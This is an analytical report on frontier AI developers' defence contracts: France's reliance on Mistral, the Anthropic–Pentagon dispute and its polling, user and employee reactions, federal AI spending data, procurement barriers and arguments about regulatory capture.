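The disadvantage of choosing a national supplier depends heavily on how far Mistral is behind the strongest American developers. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral is not behind in finding software vulnerabilities. He accused an American competitor of "marketing fear" and said Mistral's models could discover every flaw that Anthropic's Mythos was known to have found. He offered no test results, and confirming a known flaw is much easier than discovering it.

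Other evidence suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that, at about the same time, the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their most capable cybersecurity models. European officials would have had little reason to ask if Mistral could offer the same thing. Latombe also mentioned that Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, had not tried Mythos himself, and without access to a foreign model a government has no good way to measure what it is missing.

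Nobody disputes that American developers also have more money than Mistral for training models. Mistral is spending about €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Mensch put American spending on AI at about $1 trillion, but that figure covers a whole industry and includes construction, so the two are not comparable.

Many military tasks may not need the best available model. An office that wants to search maintenance manuals, for example, would gain little from a model slightly better than one that already does the job. Cyber defence is different because an attacker may be using the best model available. Mensch nevertheless argues that France should never let Mythos scan the army's code, because the resulting dependence would be "irremediable". Secrecy is a sound reason for concern, since a foreign company could learn where the army's software is weak. The claim about dependence is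 less convincing, because the army could use a different tool for its next scan. Refusing the scan would also leave the flaws in place for someone else to find.

### French control or European control

In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". The ministry's statement, reprinted in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), says this lets it use exceptional purchasing procedures allowed by EU law, which could cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks. The ministry also promised to "control the dependencies to which it consents", a more modest aim than having no dependencies.

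Faster purchasing could help new companies, as Vautrin hopes, or make it easier to keep buying from Mistral without competition. France's arms procurement agency seems aware of the danger of lock-in. It is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that start-ups and AMIAD can add their own AI to military systems, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Open architectures would address the Pentagon's problem with Palantir, whose platform is harder to replace than the model.

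France's partners do not necessarily regard a French system as a European one. Arcadia, a French command and control programme that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win EU funding in 2026. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that it was considered too French, while the shortlisted bids included manufacturers from several countries. A Polish or Spanish general who switched from an American supplier to Arcadia would still depend on another state, though this would probably be an improvement if the concern is dependence on the United States.

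### Britain's memoranda, and the effect of the Anthropic dispute

Britain has instead signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. These describe plans to use AI in public services and to cooperate on research and security, but they are not binding. A department that wants the models still needs a contract, and a company could abandon the plans without owing damages. France's memorandum of March 2025 was similar, and the contract that December gave the armed forces a way to place orders.

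The memoranda may still matter politically, since both sides would find it awkward to withdraw. But they don't give Britain model weights or a guaranteed supply.

AMIAD signed its contract with Mistral more than two months before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, so France's choice was not a response to the exclusion. Vautrin's declaration came afterwards, but the ministry justified it by the need to be ready for a major war by 2030 and did not mention Anthropic. At the hearing, Latombe raised the dispute as a question about ethics, not as a reason to drop American suppliers. Mensch came closer to making that argument when he said that the risk of losing access to essential AI was "not theoretical", but he named no case, and his company competes with those suppliers.

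The dispute could give a European government two different reasons for concern. One is that the US government can punish an American developer and disrupt its foreign customers in the process. The other, which the Pentagon shared, is that a supplier may set its own rules on military use. Mistral addresses both concerns, but it addresses the second only because its current managers choose not to set such rules.

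### Is a national champion easier to pressure?

Mistral does not seem to depend much on the French state for revenue. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies worldwide account for 20% of its software revenue, and French ones for 10%. He expected total revenue to reach €1 billion by the end of 2026, so French public purchases would be €100 million at most. About a quarter of sales are outside Europe. Luxembourg has a large contract to use Mistral in its central administration and is now also a shareholder.

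Revenue is a poor measure of a government's leverage, however. Anthropic feared losing far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth, because its home government could also put pressure on its other customers. France also has leverage over Mistral beyond its contracts. It owns shares through Bpifrance, applies export controls and can block a foreign buyer. Mistral also wants faster permits for data centres and public spending that goes to European AI companies, both of which Mensch asked for at the hearing. Mistral therefore has good reasons to avoid a public quarrel with its government, even if it could survive the loss of every French contract.

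Mistral is protected by France's lack of a domestic replacement. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace it. If France excluded Mistral, it could keep running the model weights it already held, but it would have to return to the foreign suppliers it was trying to avoid for newer models. So the French government can probably put more pressure on Mistral than any single foreign customer could, but it can hardly threaten to drop the company.

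A developer with many state customers is less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them as a buyer. This protects it less against its home government, which has legal powers over the company that foreign sales do not reduce. Mistral's position is untested because, as far as is publicly known, it has not yet refused the French state anything.

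## How users, staff and the public responded

Unlike Mistral, Anthropic had publicly refused its government. Some users deleted ChatGPT in response, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court. Polls of Americans, which began before the Pentagon's deadline, found more support for Anthropic's position than for the Pentagon's. Supporting that position does not necessarily mean trusting Anthropic, and most of the evidence covers only a few weeks.

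### Trust in what?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, notes that people thinking about defence distinguish between trust in AI and trust in organisations. For example, someone can think a model gives good answers but doubt the company that makes it and fear what the government might do with it.

Public trust in AI was low before the dispute came to a head. In mid-February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI little or not at all. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% said a month later that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same share as in April 2025.

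The best baseline for public confidence in AI companies is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults that ended four days before Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. The detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. All four frontier developers signed their Pentagon agreements between those two dates. The question covered US companies in general, so it could easily miss a change in views of OpenAI or Google.

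Confidence in the government was lower still. Pew found that 67% had little or none in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Trust in the government's own use of AI was similarly low. In March, 61% said they had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. These answers depend partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have swapped places on whether the government can regulate AI.

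Other surveys do show attitudes getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, and that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. But people have many reasons to become more negative about AI, including fear for their jobs, and neither result isolates the effect of military contracts.

### Who should set the limits

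Several pollsters asked Americans whether a developer should be able to restrict what the military does with its model. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll that Morning Consult ran for a technology think tank on 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline. Economist/YouGov (2026), ARI and the polling firm Change Research (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026) ran polls after the exclusion. The advocacy group Demand Progress reported another in a press release, *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

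| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Do companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government wants to use their products differently? | 67% yes |
| ITIF, same poll | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | 44% restrict, 25% any way, 32% unsure |
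| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate, 12% require access, 16% ban the company from US business, 31% unsure |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Who decides if a company objects to some military uses? | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
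| Change Research, same poll | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% unsure |

Whenever people had to choose between the company and the military, more chose the company, but the size of the lead depended heavily on the question. In ITIF's poll, support for company limits fell by 14 points when the same respondents had to weigh those limits against full access for national security. When Change Research offered a compromise, almost a quarter of respondents chose it.

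None of these questions described the Pentagon's actual demand, which was for "any lawful use". "Any way it wants" and "unrestricted" are both broader, and a person who rejects them might accept "any lawful use", so the wording probably understates support for the Pentagon. ARI also didn't offer the answer that many people might consider obvious, that the government should buy from someone else.

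Some of the questions also used Anthropic's description of the dispute. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that the company won sympathy by talking about "mass surveillance" even though the government already considered that illegal. The article overlooks the personal data that agencies can legally buy. But the phrase probably did help Anthropic, and few respondents are likely to have known what the law allows.

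In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard not much or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. One voter told Change Research that Anthropic could not dictate how its technology was used because it had accepted $200 million, though that sum was only the agreement's ceiling.

People's feelings about the administration also affect their answers. Change Research named Hegseth in its question, and in that week's Economist/YouGov poll 43% of Americans viewed him unfavourably and 29% favourably. The country was at war with Iran, and AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) had just found that 56% had little or no trust in the president's judgment about using force.

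Republicans may have turned against Anthropic after Trump attacked it. On 25 February, 43% of them told ITIF that companies should be allowed to restrict military use. Two days later, Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". In the March Economist/YouGov poll, 24% of Republicans sided with the companies and 47% with the military, while Democrats chose the companies by 64% to 10% (YouGov, 2026). However, the two pollsters asked different questions, so wording could explain some or all of the drop among Republicans.

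People can support a company's right to set limits without trusting the company much. ITIF also asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board got 22%, AI companies and the military got 14% each, and 25% were unsure. Many of the 53% who would let companies restrict military use must therefore trust someone else more. They may see the company as a useful check on a government they also distrust. In Change Research's poll, respondents who answered "something else" often wanted Congress to make the rules, as Tillipman does.

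### Surveillance, weapons and rival countries

Wording has an even larger effect on questions about surveillance. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 American adults by dialling random phone numbers from 19 to 23 March. They split almost evenly on the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", with 45% in favour and 44% against. When ARI asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 24% said yes and 62% said no.

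These results are compatible because the questions differed. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the surveillance but not its targets, so a respondent may have pictured a foreign base. In ARI's question, the respondent was a possible target. In ITIF's poll, 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant, a condition that was not in the other two questions.

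Public support for AI weapons depends on what other countries are doing. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). They found that 39% favoured developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% were opposed. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% when the question supposed that other countries had developed such weapons first. Both supporters and opponents of AI weapons can therefore quote figures from the survey to claim that the public agrees with them.

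*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the most careful study of which uses people accept, reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. They were surveyed in January 2026, before the Anthropic dispute peaked. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Average support was above the midpoint for almost every use in every country. The autonomous defence system scored lowest everywhere, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. An autonomous weapon designed for attack would probably have scored lower.

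People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Support for military AI was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a scale of AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each step towards a more hawkish view of military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they did not want to face a powerful technology without having it themselves. These correlations come from a single survey, but they suggest that people who find ChatGPT useful at work may be more willing to accept its use in a military headquarters.

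### Where military work wins support

A developer that works with the military can expect approval from some groups. In Quinnipiac's poll, Republicans supported the military's use of AI to select targets by 56% to 27%, while Americans as a whole opposed it by 51% to 36%. The oldest respondents, born before 1946, supported it by 47% to 32%, while Generation Z opposed it by 69% to 24%. In Change Research's poll, Republicans sided with Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, and one of them compared Anthropic to a company that makes forks and forbids customers to use them right-handed.

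People who were optimistic about AI were also more likely to support unrestricted military use. YouGov found that among those who expected AI to have mostly positive effects on society, 45% favoured letting the military use it any way it wants and 40% favoured company restrictions. Among those who expected negative effects, 18% favoured unrestricted use and 52% favoured restrictions.

This is evidence of support for military AI, but only indirect evidence of trust in the suppliers, because these pollsters did not ask whether a Pentagon contract makes a company more trustworthy. Some people might reasonably think it does, since the military presumably checks what it buys. However, people close to the military did not reliably support the Pentagon. Voters from military families sided with Anthropic by 44% to 35%, a smaller lead than among voters generally.

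### Deleted apps

OpenAI announced its classified agreement late on 27 February. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT phone app were 295% higher than the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, which is a better baseline than a single day.

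Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so even a tripled rate could mean a small loss for ChatGPT, though possibly a large gain for Claude. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, ChatGPT would lose an extra 0.8% of its users over four days at triple that rate. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if all those people moved to Claude, Claude's audience would grow by 48%.

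The other figures point to a modest loss for OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily US app users fell by 13% on the Saturday and declined further that weekend, but were then only 2% below the previous week. US visits to its website fell more, by 17% from a week earlier. The app received more than 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March alone, though people who rarely use it can also leave reviews.

Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, when it reached first place among US apps, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But Claude had already climbed from 124th in Apple's US store in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Anthropic had also recently made it easier to switch by letting users import their saved "memory" from other chatbots. The dispute clearly helped,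 but it probably does not explain the whole rise.

Downloads don't measure trust either. Some people install an app because it is in the news, and others may want to punish its competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) describes a growing awareness that chatbots may not be capable enough for war. The dispute could therefore improve a user's opinion of Anthropic while lowering their opinion of its product.

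Lee's figures stop on 3 March, so they don't show how many people came back to ChatGPT. They do cover the days that mattered for the contract, including 2 March, when OpenAI published its stronger surveillance wording. OpenAI could not have known then whether the losses would last. The fear of losing customers may have given users more influence than one would expect from the number who left.

### Employees and investors in court

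On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting it. The brief had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The signatories warned that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Four days later, employees of the two companies filed another brief, in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists them as acting "in Their Personal Capacities", so they were not taking a side on behalf of their employers.

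The signatories chose themselves, so the brief cannot show what most staff thought. Some colleagues who agreed may have kept quiet to protect their jobs, and there was no equivalent document for those who disagreed to sign. The brief does show that some people with a lot to lose, at least one of them very senior, objected enough to say so in public.

The 2026 brief also asked for much less than the Google employees of 2018, who wanted their own company to leave Project Maven. It asked judges to protect a competitor from the government, which would not have hurt Google or OpenAI and might one day have protected them too. It put little pressure on either company over its own military work, and Google signed its classified agreement seven weeks later.

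Investors joined the case on 13 March to support Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion. The Freedom Economy Business Association led their brief, and the docket lists eight others with it: Candide Group, Investor Advocates for Social Justice, Mission Driven Finance, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network, Pluralize Capital and two individuals. By late April, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and Humanize Wealth had also joined the case in support.

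Several of these groups invest with social aims as well as for profit, as their names suggest. The docket does not show whether any of them owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their brief is evidence that some investors saw the exclusion as a threat, but it reveals little about the views of the funds and technology companies that finance the frontier developers. Those backers can pressure a board in private, so they have less need to write to a court.

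## Where federal AI money goes, and what it does to competition

Federal spending on AI has grown steeply since 2023, but the largest recorded sums go to defence contractors and consultancies. Frontier developers earn little directly from the government. They could lose far more than that income if a dispute with the government led to a ban that also drove away their other customers, a risk their investors have to consider.

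### What the contract records show

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution analysis by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), found 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. Potential value is roughly what agencies would spend if they used every option and placed every order.

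| | 2022 analysis | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2016 to January 2022 | January 2022 to September 2023 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| Obligated | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Pentagon's share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |

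Obligations rose by 966% between the last two analyses, from $675 million to $7.2 billion. A month later, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) repeated the percentage but gave the baseline as $355 million. This must be a mistake, because $355 million is the potential value from the 2022 analysis, and a rise from that figure to $7.2 billion would be more than 1,900%. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a summary by Dawson, Denford and Desouza on IBM's website, also uses $675 million.

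Even with the right baseline, 966% is not a yearly growth rate, because the periods differ in length. The 2024 totals also seem to include some older contracts, since the authors count 657 Pentagon contracts that year but only 489 new contracts across the whole government. They report that the Pentagon's potential spending grew by 1,605%, but their figures of $4.3 billion and $90.7 billion imply about 2,000%. Spending has clearly risen a great deal, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The latest obligations average about $2.9 billion a year over 30 months.

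The Pentagon signed 76% of the contracts but accounts for nearly all of their potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services has $138 million and NASA $45 million. Pentagon contracts average about $69 million in potential value, compared with about $2.5 million at other agencies. The Pentagon's share needs some care because part of that difference may come from broad technology contracts that mention AI among many other things. A word search cannot distinguish these from contracts for an AI model.

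Dawson and colleagues list Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the suppliers with the most contract value. None is a frontier developer. MITRE runs research centres for the government, and ECS held the Maven contract under which Microsoft and Amazon worked. The federal "AI market" in these records therefore consists mostly of connecting, adapting and advising on AI.

### What the records leave out

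When an agency uses Claude or ChatGPT through a reseller or integrator, the public record shows a payment to the middleman. Some of that money goes to the developer, but outsiders cannot see how much, and they cannot see classified awards either.

Near-free offers create the opposite problem. An agency might give thousands of employees a chatbot for $1, which would add almost nothing to a count of contract dollars, even though those employees may come to depend on the product.

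Agencies also buy some AI as part of other software. GAO found that GSA had bought a system for tracking building maintenance, and that the supplier later added an unrequested chatbot. A search of contract records for "AI" could easily miss such a purchase. The records are a reasonable guide to the growth of AI contracting, but a poor one to how widely the government uses any particular model. Determining how much a developer relies on government money also requires the developer's own accounts.

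### How much a developer depends on the money

The four Pentagon agreements of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, or 0.9% of the $91.8 billion in potential value. The Pentagon obligated just under $8 million at signing, about 0.1% of the $7.2 billion.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Its Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which Anthropic earns $200 million in about 26 hours. The Pentagon's quarterly maximum would have been 0.15% of that revenue.

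The agreement was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been 1.8% of it. That share fell to a twelfth of its earlier level in a year because Anthropic's other business grew so fast. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after excluding the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

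A fairer test would include all of Anthropic's government customers. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports from the company's March 2026 court filings that Anthropic expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from the public sector in 2026. That included more than $150 million from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. At $125 million a quarter, the public sector would have supplied about 2.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter (roughly $4.8 billion, estimated from its later growth) and 0.7% in the third.

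Anthropic was giving up a promising government business, though it could afford the loss. The annual rate of government sales quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years.

Later awards to its rivals are harder to assess. Cyber Command's $3.5 million award to OpenAI is tiny, but the Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under the classified agreements of May 2026, which could be much more than the prototype awards. A developer's AI income also may not show how much leverage the government has over it. The Pentagon listed SpaceX, not xAI, as its classified supplier, and SpaceX also launches rockets for the government, so officials who wanted to pressure xAI could threaten contracts unrelated to Grok.

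### Why a ban is more powerful than a lost contract

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the orders of February 2026 put "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from Pentagon work alone. Allowing for how broadly each customer might interpret the ban, he estimated that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement.

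Some of the early losses came from companies with no obvious military business. The Standard reports that the dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million, almost as much as the ceiling on the Pentagon contract. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. The partner that stopped using Claude in its work with the Food and Drug Administration had been expected to bring in more than $100 million in future sales.

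These figures come from executives asking a judge for emergency help, so they had reason to stress the harm. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled from the first quarter to the third, even though the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. Judge Lin's injunction limited the orders for most of that time, but the growth still suggests that most commercial customers stay once they believe the dispute won't affect them.

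The ban can spread because defence contractors had to certify their compliance, as Fortune (2026) reported, and some could not be sure they had complied. *Brief of Amicus Curiae of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, gives the example of a contractor whose software relies on more than 800 open-source packages. Volunteers may have used Claude Code to fix some of them, but the contractor has no way to find out because the resulting code is ordinary text. A developer of hospital software might also worry if the hospital has a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

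Some of these fears probably went beyond what the law requires. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's regulations under the older of the two supply chain statutes exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. But a two-person company may need a lawyer to establish that, and many small software firms cannot afford one, so it may be cheaper to drop Claude altogether. ACT | The App Association also warns that software developers may start to prefer older tools that are unlikely to attract the government's attention. If so, a ban would also affect competition among AI developers in the private market, putting any company that seems likely to quarrel with officials at a disadvantage.

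Anthropic now warns investors that customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in S-1 filings, partly to avoid being sued later, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the losses are.

The government can also hurt a developer that sells it nothing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that something similar could happen again.

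A developer can therefore refuse government money fairly easily, at least while its commercial sales are growing. It is much more vulnerable to pressure through customers who also sell to the government. How vulnerable depends largely on whether Lin's ruling against the wider ban survives. If it does, the government's strongest threat will be illegal, though nervous customers may react before a judge can step in.

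### What GAO found about the buyers

The level of competition also depends on whether agencies can judge what suppliers offer. For its April 2026 audit, GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA, and read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. The sample is not representative, and it predates the main deals with frontier developers, which GAO examined in less depth.

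Officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department described six areas of difficulty:

- Agencies have too few data scientists and engineers. Veterans Affairs officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier of software that helps assess benefit claims.
- Rights to data and intellectual property are hard to settle. The federal disaster agency could not share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it made the award.
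- The ordinary purchasing process is too slow for technology that changes every few months.
- Requirements are difficult to write. Maven began without clear ones, and officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries.
- There are no well-defined, universal tests of AI systems, so each agency has to work out how to check its own.
- Prices are unpredictable. One proposal would have charged about $300,000 a year for AI in each of the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicles, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected it.

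None of the four agencies that GAO studied in depth required staff to record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool for detecting suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the extra cost. Staff recorded no lessons, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. Disaster officials noticed that their damage model had trouble distinguishing types of home, but did not record this for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting lessons systematically, and they agreed.

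Poor records also help established suppliers. A company that sells to ten agencies knows what each one paid and which terms it accepted, while each agency may know only its own deal. If a small company does excellent work for one agency, buyers at other agencies may never hear of it and may choose a company they already know.

Maven's managers gave relatively small contracts to several AI suppliers and tested the results before committing to anything larger. This approach could help newcomers because it would let a small firm compete on how well its product works. GAO wants agencies to share methods like this.

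### Do clearances and secure computing favour large firms?

A newcomer has to spend money on government work long before it earns any from it. Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance. It also needed approval to handle sensitive unclassified data, which it received in June 2025, a month before its Pentagon agreement. A start-up that kept ten engineers ready for government work during an 18-month wait, at a hypothetical $250,000 each per year, would spend $3.75 million, almost twice what the Pentagon obligated to each developer in July 2025. That could use up much of its first funding round.

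The need for secure computing is another obstacle for small firms. A firm can avoid building its own secure systems by running its product on an approved cloud or an integrator's platform. This saves time, but it gives the owner of the cloud or platform a share of the revenue and some influence over which customers the firm can reach. The owner may also be a competitor, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell both cloud computing and AI.

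There are good reasons for these requirements. A foreign intelligence service could exploit a badly protected start-up on a classified network, and a small company may be less able to defend itself. The case for reform is mainly about delay and repeated paperwork, which keep out secure small firms along with insecure ones.

Small companies win federal AI contracts. In the Brookings data, 87% of suppliers had only one or two AI contracts, and agencies reserved about 34% of contracts, by number rather than value, for small businesses. Denford and colleagues consider the number of small suppliers a sign of a healthy market. It might be, but the 87% figure would be the same if most newcomers won a small trial contract and never won a larger one. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years and count how many won larger contracts.

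The paper also found a significant number of contracts that agencies awarded without competition. It suggests that in a young market only one firm may be able to do a particular job. A less comfortable explanation is that a competitive contract can lead to a later one without competition. In Maven's case, Palantir won the development work in a competition and was then the only company that could license the result.

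Other transaction agreements are supposed to make it easier for new companies to work with the government, but in July 2025 the Pentagon used them for four of the best-funded AI companies in the world. Its classified agreements of May 2026 included a start-up, Reflection, so small companies can evidently get in, though one example doesn't show how many others tried.

### The precedent of the defence industry

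The defence industry shows how few suppliers a government market can end up with. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, told executives at a dinner the industry nicknamed "the Last Supper" that falling budgets could not support all their companies. A wave of mergers followed. The Pentagon encouraged them to save money, but later worried that it had too few bidders. In a 2022 report on competition, it counted five major aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s.

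The comparison is weak for frontier developers. Defence budgets were falling in 1993, while AI spending is rising. A missile maker sells mostly to governments, so losing a large order might force it to merge, whereas Anthropic could lose every federal contract and still have most of its revenue. The number of frontier developers depends much more on the cost of building and running models. Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Very few companies could afford to compete at that level, even if the Pentagon made clearances free and instant.

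Integrators are more like the old defence contractors. Much of what they sell is specific to government, and their connections to military data take years to build. A larger rival has reason to buy a small firm that already has cleared staff and an approved product instead of waiting for its own approvals. The Pentagon would have to watch for mergers among integrators to keep a choice of platforms as well as models.

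## The public-interest case, the capture arguments and the proposed remedies

The government's AI deals make it reliant on a few suppliers, but defenders of the deals think the benefits outweigh this drawback. Critics reply that the deals lead to capture, by which some mean that companies steer the government and others mean that the government steers companies.

### The case for the deals

The Pentagon's main argument, made by Emil Michael, is that a private company should not set the US military's rules. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, an AI supplier, agrees. A company can rewrite its usage policy at any time, and citizens cannot vote it out. If every supplier enforced its own policy, two analysts working under the same law could face different rules because their offices had bought different models. Even the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported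 Anthropic in court, accepts that the government may decline to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms.

Defenders also argue that democracies need the best models because their rivals want them too. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes a race to deploy military AI that China is "equally intent on winning". Scale AI sells data and testing services to the Pentagon, so it has a stake in that argument. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) made a more concrete argument, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). They said that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. An attacker may need only one weakness, so a defender with a worse model could be at a serious disadvantage.

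Officials also learn what AI can do by using it. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the military's GenAI.mil platform reached 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42% of the defence workforce. The author was director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped to build the platform, when it launched. Users had processed 11 million documents, or about one per user per month, so many of them had probably learned only a little.

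Kane and Chaudhry argue in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that a military gains more from spreading a capability widely than from being the first to field the most advanced system. If they are right, learning by use matters a great deal, but having the best model matters less than Scale AI suggests.

The last argument is that a large customer can demand better security than a developer would choose on its own. If foreign spies stole a model, the developer would lose some business, but other people would suffer most of the harm from any attacks that followed. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports Michael's view that suppliers have a duty to prevent this.

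This is a strong case for buying frontier models, but a much weaker one for keeping safety rules secret or cutting a developer off from customers with no connection to the military.

### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the state can give them things the market will not, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors. Slow security clearances could act as such a barrier. But a rule can help established companies by accident, so showing that they gain from it does not prove capture.

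The Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of obtaining ones that benefit them.

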